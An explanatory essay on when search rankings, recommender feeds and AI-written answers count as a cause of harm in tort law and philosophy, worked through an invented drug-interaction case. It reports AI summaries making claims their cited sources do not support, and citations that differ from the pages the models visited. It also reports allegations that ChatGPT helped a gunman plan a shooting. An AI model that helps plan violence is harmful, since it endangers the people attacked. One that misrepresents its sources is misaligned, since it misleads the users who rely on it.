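# When an AI system that selects information counts as a cause of harm

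## The outputs, the people involved and the example used throughout

Search engines, social media feeds and AI answer tools determine which pages, posts and videos people see, in what order and, increasingly, in what words. People sometimes get hurt by acting on what they see, as when a patient follows bad medical advice or a teenager copies a dangerous stunt. Whether the system that selected the information counts as a cause of the harm is a question for tort law, which makes people and companies pay for injuries they are responsible for, and for the philosophy of causation and responsibility. Courts and philosophers may conclude that the system caused the harm, merely let it happen, or did neither.

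These systems produce two kinds of output. A ranked list, such as a page of search results or a recommended feed, is an ordered set of other people's pages, posts or videos. A written answer, such as a chatbot's reply or the summary above search results, is text that an AI model composes from several sources. Both go through several steps, and at each step a program selects, drops or adds material. Disputes about causation are largely about those steps.

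### How a ranked list comes about

A search engine takes a query, retrieves pages that respond to it from an index (a stored catalogue of the web), and then ranks them. This description comes from the findings of fact in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

A feed can select items without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a simplified design that many commercial feeds share. Moderation first removes items that break the rules of the operator, the company that builds or runs the system. When a user opens the app, a fast program selects a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. Another program scores each candidate, usually by predicting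 how likely the user is to click on it, watch it or share it. The highest-scoring items go into the feed. Many systems then reorder these items so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

The social network X offers a more concrete case, because it publishes the code of its "For You" feed. The first release of the current version came out in January 2026, as the trade news site PPC Land reported. According to the description that X (2026) attached to its May update, the program gathers recent posts from accounts that the user follows, along with posts from the rest of the network that match the user's past behaviour. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts that the user has already seen and posts from accounts that the user has blocked. For each post that is left, a model predicts the probability of fifteen reactions, among them a like, a reply, a share, a block and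 a report. The program combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of reactionᵢ)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a report counts −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a report scores 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so it ranks lower even though the user is more likely to like it. The program then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts that the user does not follow, and keeps the top posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. The system also adds advertisements.

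None of the fifteen predictions is about whether a post is true. A false claim lowers a post's score only to the extent that it changes how the user is likely to react.

The user's reactions also shape the next list. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a 2026 primer for judges by Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, describes a loop in which every click or pause becomes data for the next prediction. It compares the feed to a grocery store whose shelves rearrange themselves as each customer walks past. The food, which other companies make, stands for "content", and the store's decisions about where to put it stand for "design". An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, paid for the primer, and the distinction suits plaintiffs, who would generally rather sue over a company's design than over a stranger's post. But it describes a ranked list accurately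 enough, since other people write the items and the operator's program selects and orders them.

### How a written answer comes about

Chatbots and AI search summaries run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that a model relying only on its training lacks information newer than its training data and can produce "hallucinations", false statements that sound plausible. To address these weaknesses, operators connect the model to a search engine, a technique called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. A program turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves pages and feeds text from them to the model, which writes a reply with links.

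The system first rewrites the user's question, before it finds any pages. In an example Google gives website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may add searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what the ChatGPT website did with 80 questions, running each one 20 times on both version 5.3 and version 5.5. ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words in the runs where they could observe its searches. When the question was in Chinese, ChatGPT searched only in English in roughly two thirds of the runs.

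Retrieval then selects a small set of pages and drops the rest. Google's own models rely on a technology called FastSearch. The court found that it is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, and that its results are of lower quality. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT retrieved about 19 main pages per answer in version 5.3, 23 in version 5.5 and 74 in a slower "Thinking" version, and it cited between six and eight. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent commercial questions to a small OpenAI model through the developer interface and counted 26 pages consulted and 3 cited. The two studies measured different products, and Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT attached to a citation without displaying them separately, which raises their citation count.

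A written answer also draws on a ranking that the user never sees. The model that Chen and Koudas tested cited 44% of the pages that its own search had put first and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty. Some of that gap could exist because the top pages were better. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, they took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and showed them to models in eight different orders. The OpenAI model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Position made no difference for Google's Gemini model.

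The selection also varies between runs. Jiang and colleagues report that between 41% and 45% of the pages ChatGPT found for a given question in the 20 runs appeared in only one run. Two people who type the same words on the same day can therefore receive answers that draw on different pages.

The model then writes the text, leaving out most of what the pages contain, and it can add claims that none of them makes. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending searches. A summary appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of the claims conflicted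 with the cited pages, and about 7% had no counterpart in the text they could extract, though some of these may have had support behind a paywall. Source quality and summary accuracy were largely independent, so a summary could misstate a good page. Trending searches include a lot of news and entertainment, and the rate of unsupported claims could be higher or lower for private medical questions.

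Some of what a model adds comes from its training. In 46% of the cases where the OpenAI model in Chen and Koudas's study named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand.

Attaching citations is a further step, and the links need not match the selected sources or the written answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that operators often do not disclose their decisions about how sources are selected, answers written and links displayed, and that a link can appear beside a sentence that the linked page does not support. The links can also leave out pages that played a part. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarises a study by Strauss and colleagues of about 14,000 conversations, which found a substantial gap between the pages that models apparently visited and the pages that they cited. The links alone are therefore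 an incomplete record of why an answer came out as it did.

Operators add their own cautions and sometimes withhold the answer altogether. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that the company sets a higher bar for sources on topics such as health and money, that summaries for many of these searches tell people when to consult an expert, and that Google tries to avoid showing summaries on dangerous topics. It also acknowledges that the system may misinterpret a page or miss its context, and that AI Mode may answer differently depending on whether a user asks why an iguana is a good pet or why it is not. Google's help pages tell users that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advise them to check important information in more than one place.

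### The people involved

A typical case involves a source (the person or page whose content the system selects), the system, its operator, and a user who reads the output and acts on it. Sometimes the injured person is someone else, such as a child whose father follows a wrong dose in the output. Stray and colleagues include non-users among those whom recommender systems affect, along with users, creators and platforms.

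Chen and Koudas describe a growing industry that advises publishers on how to earn citations in AI answers, so a misleading page may appear in an answer partly because of its owner's efforts.

"The operator" can also be several companies. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2025 that Microsoft licensed some of the models behind its Copilot chatbot from OpenAI, that Perplexity built its answer tool on models that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek had trained, and that Google supplied Meta with search results for grounding. A wrong answer may therefore involve one company that trained the model, another that found the pages and a third that showed the user the reply.

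### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether a system "caused" an injury may be asking any of four questions. The first is about cause in fact, or whether the output made a difference to whether the harm happened. The answer depends on the baseline, which is the alternative output or situation that we compare the actual output with. The second is about proximate cause, a legal limit on liability that concerns which causes in fact are close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to them. The third is about duty, or whether the defendant had to take care to protect this person from this kind of harm. The fourth is about blame, or whether someone deserves criticism given what they knew, intended and could have done differently.

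The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose a hardware shop sells a ladder, and a thief steals it from the buyer's garden and uses it to climb through a window he could not otherwise have reached. The sale is a cause in fact of the burglary, but a court would almost certainly deny that it is a proximate cause. The shop had no duty to guard the neighbours against the thief, and nobody would blame the shopkeeper. Conversely, a lifeguard who sleeps through a shift on which nobody swims neglects a duty and deserves blame but causes no harm.

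Courts put these questions to the operator, because a program has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. In law, blame mostly takes the form of fault, above all negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Philosophers ask about the operator too, but they also ask whether a program that puts a false page first does harm, by bringing it about, or allows it, by failing to prevent it. They can ask this without treating the program as a moral agent, because a storm can cause a death without deserving blame. A system could likewise bring about an injury even though its operator took every reasonable precaution.

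### The drug example

In this invented case, a user asks whether it is safe to take drug A with drug B. The system finds twelve pages on the question. Eight warn against the combination, and four wrongly say it is safe.

Twelve pages is an ordinary number for one answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search tools with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. The average number of sources cited per answer ranged from about seven to about fifteen, depending on the tool.

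In version one, the system returns a ranked list with one of the four "safe" pages at the top. In version two, it returns a written answer, "yes, it is safe". In both versions, the user takes the two drugs together and ends up in hospital.

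## Testing whether the output made a difference

Courts usually use the but-for test to decide cause in fact. Under this test, the defendant's conduct was a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test dominates American tort law because it matches people's intuitive idea of causation, according to *Three Arguable Mistakes* (2009), a law review article. The plaintiff normally has to persuade the jury that the causal connection is more likely than not. In the drug example, the user would have to show that they probably would not have taken the two drugs together if the system had not put the "safe" page first, or had not written "yes, it is safe".

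### What takes the output's place

The phrase "without the conduct" leaves open what to put in its place. Often nobody notices. If a driver had not hit a cyclist, the cyclist would have ridden on, and no one needs to ask what else the driver might have done. But something has to come first in a ranked list. If the "safe" page had not been at the top, another page would have been, and what would have happened to the user depends on which one. The same problem remains if we remove the whole system, because the user would still have had a question and would have asked a friend, read the leaflet or guessed.

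The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer thinks that every causal claim has a gap of this kind, which speakers usually fill without saying so. On his view, the full form is "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*", where c and e are the actual cause and effect, and c* and e* are alternatives to them. Schaffer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), illustrates the idea with an example from Christopher Hitchcock. Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Her moderate smoking is a cause of lung cancer compared with not smoking, but it helps to prevent lung cancer compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock concludes that "does moderate smoking cause lung cancer?" has no answer until someone names the alternative.

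In *Contrastive Causation in the Law* (2011), Schaffer argues that courts already compare the defendant's breach of duty with lawful conduct, and the injury with a better outcome for the plaintiff. Weber and De Bal's *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (2015) discusses Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. The court asks whether the boy drowned because the lifeguard napped rather than paid attention. Comparing napping with wandering off to smoke a cigarette wouldn't help, since both would breach the lifeguard's duty. Schaffer would therefore have courts ask whether the plaintiff would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully.

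Defenders of the traditional view, on which causation relates only a cause and an effect, reply that the smoking question does have an answer. It depends on whether Jane would have developed cancer if she had not smoked. This reply is plausible for smoking because abstaining is the obvious alternative. A ranked list has no obvious alternative, since the operator could have built the system in many ways. Even a traditionalist therefore has to work out what the user would have seen instead.

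### The drug example with numbers

Suppose researchers follow large groups of people who want to know whether they can combine the two drugs, and count how many end up in hospital. These rates are invented.

| What the group gets | Hospitalisations per 10,000 users | Extra hospitalisations when the "safe" page comes first |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" page first (the actual list) | 30 | – |
| No system at all | 20 | 10 |
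| The twelve pages in random order | 14 | 16 |
| A warning first | 6 | 24 |

The figure for random order follows from two of the others. Four of the twelve pages call the combination safe, so a random order puts one of them first a third of the time. If users follow the first page, the expected rate is ⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 6 = 14. With no system the rate is 20, because some people take the drugs together without asking anyone and others get bad advice.

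The same actual list accounts for 10, 16 or 24 extra hospitalisations, depending on the baseline, and multiplies the risk by 1.5, about 2.1 or 5 respectively. An expert who reports only one of these numbers has therefore already chosen a baseline.

The list with the "safe" page first still does worse than every alternative in the table, so the direction of the effect does not change. Robert Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that a causal claim compared against several alternatives is well defined only if it holds relative to all of them or none. By that standard, we can call the actual list a cause of extra hospitalisations without choosing a single baseline.

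A random list is a harder case. At 14 hospitalisations per 10,000, it prevents 6 compared with no system and adds 8 compared with a warning at the top. Like Jane's moderate smoking, it is better than one alternative and worse than another. Many real outputs are probably better than nothing but worse than they could have been, and people who argue about whether such a system "causes harm" may agree on all the facts.

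These rates describe groups, so they differ from the probability of causation, which is the chance that the list caused a particular patient's injury.

### The arguments for each baseline

An operator will usually prefer to compare its list with no system at all, which in this example gives the smallest effect. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that never opened would have misled nobody, and "without the conduct" could naturally mean without its product. But this comparison lets benefits to some users offset injuries to others. Suppose the system shows warnings most of the time, so its users do better overall than people without it. A user who got the wrong page is still worse off for it, just as a patient can be worse off for a wrong prescription from a hospital that saves many lives. It is also unclear how much the comparison should remove. A world without this operator's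 search engine still has other search engines, and a world without any search engine is hard to describe with confidence.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) argue in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* that chronological order is not neutral. It favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain more "borderline" content than a more sophisticated ranking. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item in order of arrival would be close to useless. Even on Facebook, someone would have to decide whether a chronological feed includes posts from the user's groups or posts that friends have commented on. Random and chronological orders still appeal to people who want a neutral baseline, since nobody seems to have chosen what comes first. Some US lawmakers took a similar view in the proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which would have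 exempted platforms that sorted items by date, alphabetically, at random or by user ratings.

Random order is not neutral either, because it gives every page the same chance and so favours whoever publishes the most pages. In the drug example, suppose that sellers of drug A put up twelve more copies of the "safe" page. Sixteen of the twenty-four pages are now wrong, so a random order puts a wrong page first two thirds of the time, and the expected baseline rate rises from 14 to ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 6 = 22. The measured effect of the actual list halves from 16 to 8, although the operator has changed nothing. In a chronological order, a seller could get the same advantage by republishing the page every morning. Any ordering rule gives somebody an advantage, and a rule that ignores quality gives it to people who can produce pages cheaply.

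Using the best available order as the baseline gives the largest effect, 24 per 10,000. The argument for it is that the operator had the warnings and could have put one first, so it deprived the user of an answer it could easily have given. The objection is that almost every system falls short of the best list on some question, so this baseline would make operators a cause of many harms that no reasonable effort could have prevented. It also relies on hindsight. We know the four "safe" pages are wrong because that is a premise of the example, but a program has to estimate which pages are right, and the majority can be wrong.

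Sometimes the best order leaves an item out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* holds that amplifying overtly harmful content is undesirable in an absolute sense. That suggests comparing the actual output with one in which the item never appears. In the drug example, this gives the same rate of 6, because a list without the four "safe" pages always has a warning at the top. The approach suits instructions for self-harm better than ordinary errors, which are harder to recognise as harmful.

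Operators sometimes withhold a written answer, as Google tries to do on dangerous topics, so a refusal is a realistic baseline. The rate of hospitalisation after a refusal depends on what the user does next. It might be close to 20 if people behave as though they had never asked, and much lower if the refusal prompts them to ask a pharmacist. If the system omits the summary but still shows an ordinary ranked list, the rate will be whatever that list produces. A refusal that replaces a correct warning raises the rate from 6 to 20 if users then act as people without a system do.

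A rival's output is evidence of what another company managed to do with the same web pages. If a competing search engine put a warning first on the same day, the operator will find it harder to argue that nobody could have done better. But if the rival also put the "safe" page first, the comparison shows no effect. Each company could then cite the other's output in its defense, and the more operators made the mistake, the harder it would be to find any of them a cause.

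For legal cases, Schaffer uses lawful conduct as the baseline. In negligence, that means asking what the user would have seen if the operator had taken reasonable care, which is usually less than perfection. Suppose that reasonable care would have put a warning first nine times out of ten. The baseline rate would then be 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.4, and the list would account for 21.6 extra hospitalisations per 10,000. This usefully ties the size of the effect to what the operator did wrong. It also means that a court cannot settle causation on the facts alone, because someone must first decide what the law required of the operator.

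Regulators and researchers can use more than one baseline. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, say that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, and suggest comparing several algorithms. This is also good advice for expert witnesses, because it lets a court see whether the result depends on the choice of baseline.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

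The but-for test has a well-known weakness even when everyone agrees on a baseline. Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, reports the common belief that the test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two or more forces contribute to an outcome and each alone would have been enough. Suppose that on the evening of the search, a friend also tells the user that the drugs are safe together, and the user trusts the friend and the search engine equally. If either the friend's advice or the list had been missing, the user would have relied on the other and still taken the drugs. The but-for test therefore counts neither as a cause, although the user took the drugs because of what they had heard and read.

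Preemption is a related problem, in which one factor causes an outcome that a backup would otherwise have caused. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, opens *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) with the standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's accurate throw would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though the bottle would have broken without it. In the drug example, the backup might be a health forum. If the list had not put the "safe" page first, the user would have gone to the forum, found the same false claim and taken the drugs.

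### The NESS test

The best-known alternative to the but-for test in legal theory is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Law professor Richard Wright developed it from an idea that H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed in 1959. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), Wright says a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it.

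To apply the NESS test, we start with a set of actual conditions that were together enough to make the user take the drugs. The "safe" page was at the top of the list, the user read it and trusted the search engine, and both drugs were in the cupboard. The friend's advice is not in this set. Without the page, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the page is a cause. Repeating the procedure with the friend's advice in place of the page shows that the friend is a cause too. The but-for test fails here because it requires the page to be necessary given everything else that happened, including the friend's advice. NESS only requires the page to be necessary within one set of conditions that was enough.

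The requirement that the conditions really existed deals with preemption. Wright illustrates this with two fires. If they merge and burn down a house, and each was large enough to do so alone, each is a cause. If one destroys the house before the other arrives, the later fire is not a cause, because a sufficient set that included it would also have to include a house still standing when it arrived. Similarly, the list is a cause but the forum is not, because a sufficient set that included the forum would also have to include the user reading it, which never happened.

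NESS also covers factors that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, twenty-six mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and together they made the plaintiff's land downstream unusable. The court held that all of them had caused the injury. Wright explains that some number of discharges between one and twenty-six was enough, and that each owner's discharge was necessary to a set of exactly that size. Something similar could happen with a ranked list. If a cautious user believes the drugs are safe only after reading three pages that agree, and reads all four of the "safe" ones, no single page was necessary or sufficient. But each page is necessary to a set of three that is sufficient, so each is a cause.

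Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, write that most scholars regard Wright's analysis as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Two objections matter for systems that select information. Hart and Honoré raised the older one, holding that the test does not apply to people's reasons for acting, or to someone who merely gives another person an opportunity to act. A search result affects its reader largely by supplying a reason, so under this restriction the test would not cover the drug example. Wright rejects the restriction because he wants to keep the factual question of contribution separate from judgments about responsibility. His version seems better here, because if reasons could not be causes, it would be hard to explain why the hospitalisation rate rises from 6 to 30 when the order of the pages changes.

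The other objection, made in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), is that the test looks formal but lacks a much-needed definition of "sufficient". Wright answers that a set is sufficient when every condition in a causal generalisation was actually present, such as the generalisation that a large enough fire with fuel and oxygen burns down a house. This works tolerably for fires, but nobody has a comparable generalisation about when a person will believe a web page. Even in the invented figures, only 30 in 10,000 users who saw the "safe" page first went to hospital. A court can use NESS to reason about duplicate causes but would still need evidence that a particular set of conditions was enough.

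Most cases also involve a chain from the list to the user's belief, then to the pills and then to the hospital. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) turns Wright's test into a formal definition under which causation extends along such chains. Long chains can give odd results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them and survives because they ducked, yet it sounds wrong to say the boulder saved them. Likewise, a "safe" page might alarm a nurse in the family, who then stops the user from taking the drugs, but few people would say the page kept the user safe.

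### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have tried to remove the vagueness with structural equations, which represent a situation as a set of variables and rules for how some variables determine others. The model for the list and the friend needs three variables:

- L = 1 if the list has a "safe" page at the top, and 0 otherwise.
- F = 1 if the friend says that the combination is safe, and 0 otherwise.
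- T = 1 if the user takes both drugs, and 0 otherwise.

The equation is T = max(L, F), so the user takes both drugs if the list or the friend indicates that they are safe. In the actual situation L = 1 and F = 1, so T = 1. Applying the but-for test means changing L to 0 and solving the equation again. F is still 1, so T is still 1, and the list fails the test.

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. All three versions require that the cause and the effect both happened and that the cause contain no superfluous parts, so "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire. They differ in which imaginary changes we can make to the other variables before we apply the but-for test.

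Under the 2005 version, we can set other variables to values they did not actually have. We silence the friend by setting F = 0. Now T depends on the list, since L = 0 gives T = 0 and L = 1 gives T = 1. As a safeguard, the effect must still occur when L = 1 if we return the friend to their actual behaviour. It does, because max(1, 1) = 1. The list is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the friend.

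Under the 2015 version, we can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The friend did speak, so holding F fixed means keeping it at 1, and then changing L makes no difference. Neither the list nor the friend is a cause alone. But if we change both L and F to 0, then T = 0, so the pair "L = 1 and F = 1" is the cause, and the list and the friend are each part of a cause.

Halpern says that parts of causes in the new version play much the same role as causes did in the old ones, so the difference gives a defence lawyer less of an opportunity than it might seem to. He also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 definition. A court using the newer version would do best to treat "part of a cause" as enough for cause in fact. Otherwise both the operator and the friend would escape liability, which is the result the definition is meant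 to avoid.

Halpern sees an advantage in the new version because it distinguishes this case from one in which the user wants two confirmations before taking the drugs. In that second case T = min(L, F), so each source is necessary, and each is a cause by itself under every version. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably gets things backwards. Under the 2015 definition, the two factors are separate causes when both are needed, and the pair is the cause when either is enough. On the paper's own account, the pair is the cause when both are needed. When either is enough, the cause is one or the other, and the account leaves open which.

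For preemption, we replace the friend with the forum. Let R = 1 if the user reads the false claim there, which happens exactly when the list does not show it first, so R = 1 − L. The user takes the drugs if T = max(L, R) = 1. In reality L = 1 and R = 0. The but-for test fails again, because if L were 0, the user would read the claim on the forum and still take the drugs. But under the 2015 version we can hold R at its actual value of 0, since the user did not read the claim there. With R fixed, changing L to 0 gives T = 0, so the list is a cause. The 2005 version gives the same result. Halpern treats the rock-throwing example the same way, counting Suzy's throw as a cause because Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle.

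This result depends on the model, though. Halpern shows that adding a variable can change it when either of two factors would have been enough. Suppose the friend's opinion affects this user only when the list has not already persuaded them. We add a variable B, which is 1 only if the friend calls the drugs safe and the list does not, and write T = max(L, B). Now the list is a cause and the friend is not even part of one, although both did the same things as before. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the richer model includes how the user came to act. In a lawsuit, the parties will therefore argue about which equation is right. The user's browsing history, the time of the friend's message and the user's own account of what convinced them would all be relevant.

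Halpern and Pearl acknowledged in *Causes and Explanations* that choosing a model involves many nontrivial decisions. Some philosophers think that relying on this choice makes causation less objective than it should be, since a poor model could miss a real cause. One reasonable reply is that some models fit the evidence better than others, and courts already have to choose between competing accounts of events. The approaches also disagree less than their notation suggests. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and says these conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

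### The defence that the information was available elsewhere

Operators have a practical reason to care about backup causes. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for ChatGPT's part in a shooting at Florida State University the year before. The widow of one of the two people killed also blames the company, and the PBS report *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* covers the civil case. According to the authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and the timing and place of an attack. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual information that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity.

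The statement about public sources is a causal argument, unlike the statement about encouragement, which concerns blame. The argument's strength depends on what "available" means. All twelve pages in the drug example are on the web whichever one comes first, yet the rates are 30, 14 and 6 per 10,000. Availability alone therefore doesn't prove that the output made no difference. People read a few pages and stop, so a system that chooses those pages affects what they learn even if it adds nothing to the web.

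To defeat the but-for test, the operator needs the stronger claim that this user would have found the same thing and acted on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user would have kept looking, a 50% chance that they would then have met a "safe" claim before a warning, and a 70% chance that they would have believed it. The chance that they would have taken the drugs anyway is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28%, so the list probably did make a difference. All three chances are higher for a determined searcher. Someone planning an attack may look much harder than someone with a casual question about pills, which makes the defence more plausible in a case like the Florida one.

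Whether the output made a difference depends on what it is compared with. The defence usually assumes that the user would otherwise have got no answer and then looked for the same one elsewhere. If reasonable care would have put a warning first, the comparison should be with what the user would have done after reading that warning. For example, few people who read that two drugs are dangerous together go on to look for a page that contradicts the warning.

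A model's written answer may exist nowhere else even if every fact in it is public, because the model has combined the facts and fitted them to one person's question. Whether the answer made a difference depends on how much work users would have had to do to assemble it themselves, and how many would have given up, made mistakes or come across a warning on the way. The defence that the information was already available is therefore strong for a single fact that appears on hundreds of pages, but weaker for a plan.

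Suppose the operator proves that the user would certainly have found the same claim on the forum. NESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition would still count the list as a cause, just as they count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking. Otherwise every operator could point to the others, and the harm from a falsehood they all repeated would have no cause. But Schaffer's test would give a different result if the user would have ended up in hospital even if the operator had acted lawfully. A defendant can therefore concede that the harm came about through its output and still argue that the breach left the plaintiff no worse off. Whether that should defeat a claim depends partly on what damages are for, which a definition of causation cannot settle.

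### Auditing a system by changing one thing at a time

Courts mostly have to imagine what would have happened otherwise, but with software, someone can sometimes run the alternative. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that auditors learn too little if they look only at what a system recommended. If a user's feed contains only dog videos, the algorithm may be too narrow, or the user may have ignored everything else the system offered. The recommendation depends on the algorithm, its training data and the user's history, and auditors cannot tell from the output alone which of them is responsible.

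The proposed audit has three steps. The auditor decides which changes to the training data or the user's history to consider, chooses an outcome such as the next recommendation, and computes a measure from the outcomes under those changes. One measure is reachability, the highest probability that the system will recommend a given item if the user changes at most a fixed number of their past ratings. Another is stability, which reflects how far a user's recommendations can shift when a limited number of other people change their behaviour.

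Both ideas can be adapted to the drug example. Reachability would show whether the user could have brought up a warning by rewording the question slightly. If no ordinary wording produces one, the operator will find it harder to blame the user for a poor search. Stability would show whether the seller of drug A could have pushed the "safe" page to the top with a handful of accounts. An outside auditor can use test accounts to imitate changes to a user's history, but would normally need the operator's help to retrain the system on different data.

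A different experiment changes the algorithm while keeping people's behaviour constant, which is closer to what a court needs when the complaint is about the ranking itself. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani call the result relative algorithmic amplification, the change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with another. They say a useful measure should specify the content, the baseline and the period, count how often people saw the content, and separate the effect of the algorithm from that of human behaviour. Separating them is difficult because publishers and users adapt to any new algorithm. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adjust.

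Twitter created an unusually good test in 2016, when it introduced its algorithmic timeline but kept 1% of users on the chronological one. Researchers later compared how far politicians' tweets reached in the two groups. Even then, the answer depended on the method. Individual politicians' amplification was not associated with their party, but the results for whole parties could differ. Stray and colleagues note that a judge would also have to choose a threshold, such as counting an article as amplified if over 10% more people saw it than under the baseline. The law has not settled these questions. EU DisinfoLab (2025) still described algorithmic amplification as poorly defined, and pointed to four German cases, against X, TikTok, Amazon and Meta, that are testing how platform design affects what people see.

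For written answers, the equivalent experiment is to keep the question fixed and change the material the model receives. Chen and Koudas did this when they gave models the same eight sources in different orders. An expert in the drug case could remove the four "safe" pages, or move them down, and count how often the model still wrote "yes, it is safe". A single rerun would prove little, because the pages ChatGPT finds for the same question vary so much between runs. The expert would need to run the version the user had many times, but operators replace their models often. If nobody kept the old version, or the pages it retrieved, the experiment can only approximate what this user would have seen.

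## Measuring how far ranking and written answers change what people do

Rerunning a system can show what it would have displayed, but not what the reader would have done. The invented rates in the drug example are based on the assumption that users follow the first page they see, and only studies of real people can test assumptions like this. These studies can measure an output's effect on exposure (what someone sees, opens and reads), belief, conduct and injury.

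Effects usually shrink between reading and injury because some people drop out at each step. Suppose that putting the "safe" page first, instead of a warning, raises the share of users who read it by 20 percentage points. Of these extra readers, 30% believe it, 40% of the believers take both drugs, and 10% of those who take them end up in hospital. The extra hospitalisations are 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0024, or 24 per 10,000 users, which is the gap between the two orders in the earlier table. That is a small share, but it amounts to 2,400 people for every million who ask the question.

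The multiplication works because all four figures describe the same users. Real figures come from separate studies of different people and topics, and researchers have measured exposure and belief much better than conduct or injury.

### The order of search results

Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters, by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tried the same design on topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 US residents, excluded anyone with strong views on the topic, and asked the rest about artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Participants could then spend up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google that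 listed real web pages. A third of them saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable, a third saw the reverse order, and a third saw favourable and unfavourable pages alternate. Afterwards, the number of people who held the view at the top of their list had risen by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the three experiments.

These percentages are easy to misread because they are relative. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw a biased order, and the number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. That is a 25% increase on 124, but the share of all 246 people who chose that view rose from 50% to 63%, or about 13 percentage points.

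The comparison is also between the same people before and after searching, so it includes any change that reading the pages would have produced in any order. On an 11-point scale, people who saw the hostile pages first moved 1.6 points against artificial intelligence, people who saw the favourable pages first moved 0.37 points towards it, and the control group moved 0.28 points against it. Relative to the control group, the hostile-first order therefore shifted opinion by about 1.3 points and the favourable-first order by about 0.65. Order still mattered, but the average effect stays about the same only because subtracting the control group's change reduces the first shift and increases the second.

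The data on artificial intelligence and fracking date from March 2016, and participants gave their opinions immediately after searching. Excluding people with strong views probably makes the results a poor guide to a heated election. The exclusion matters less for the drug example, since most people who ask whether two drugs are safe together have no firm opinion.

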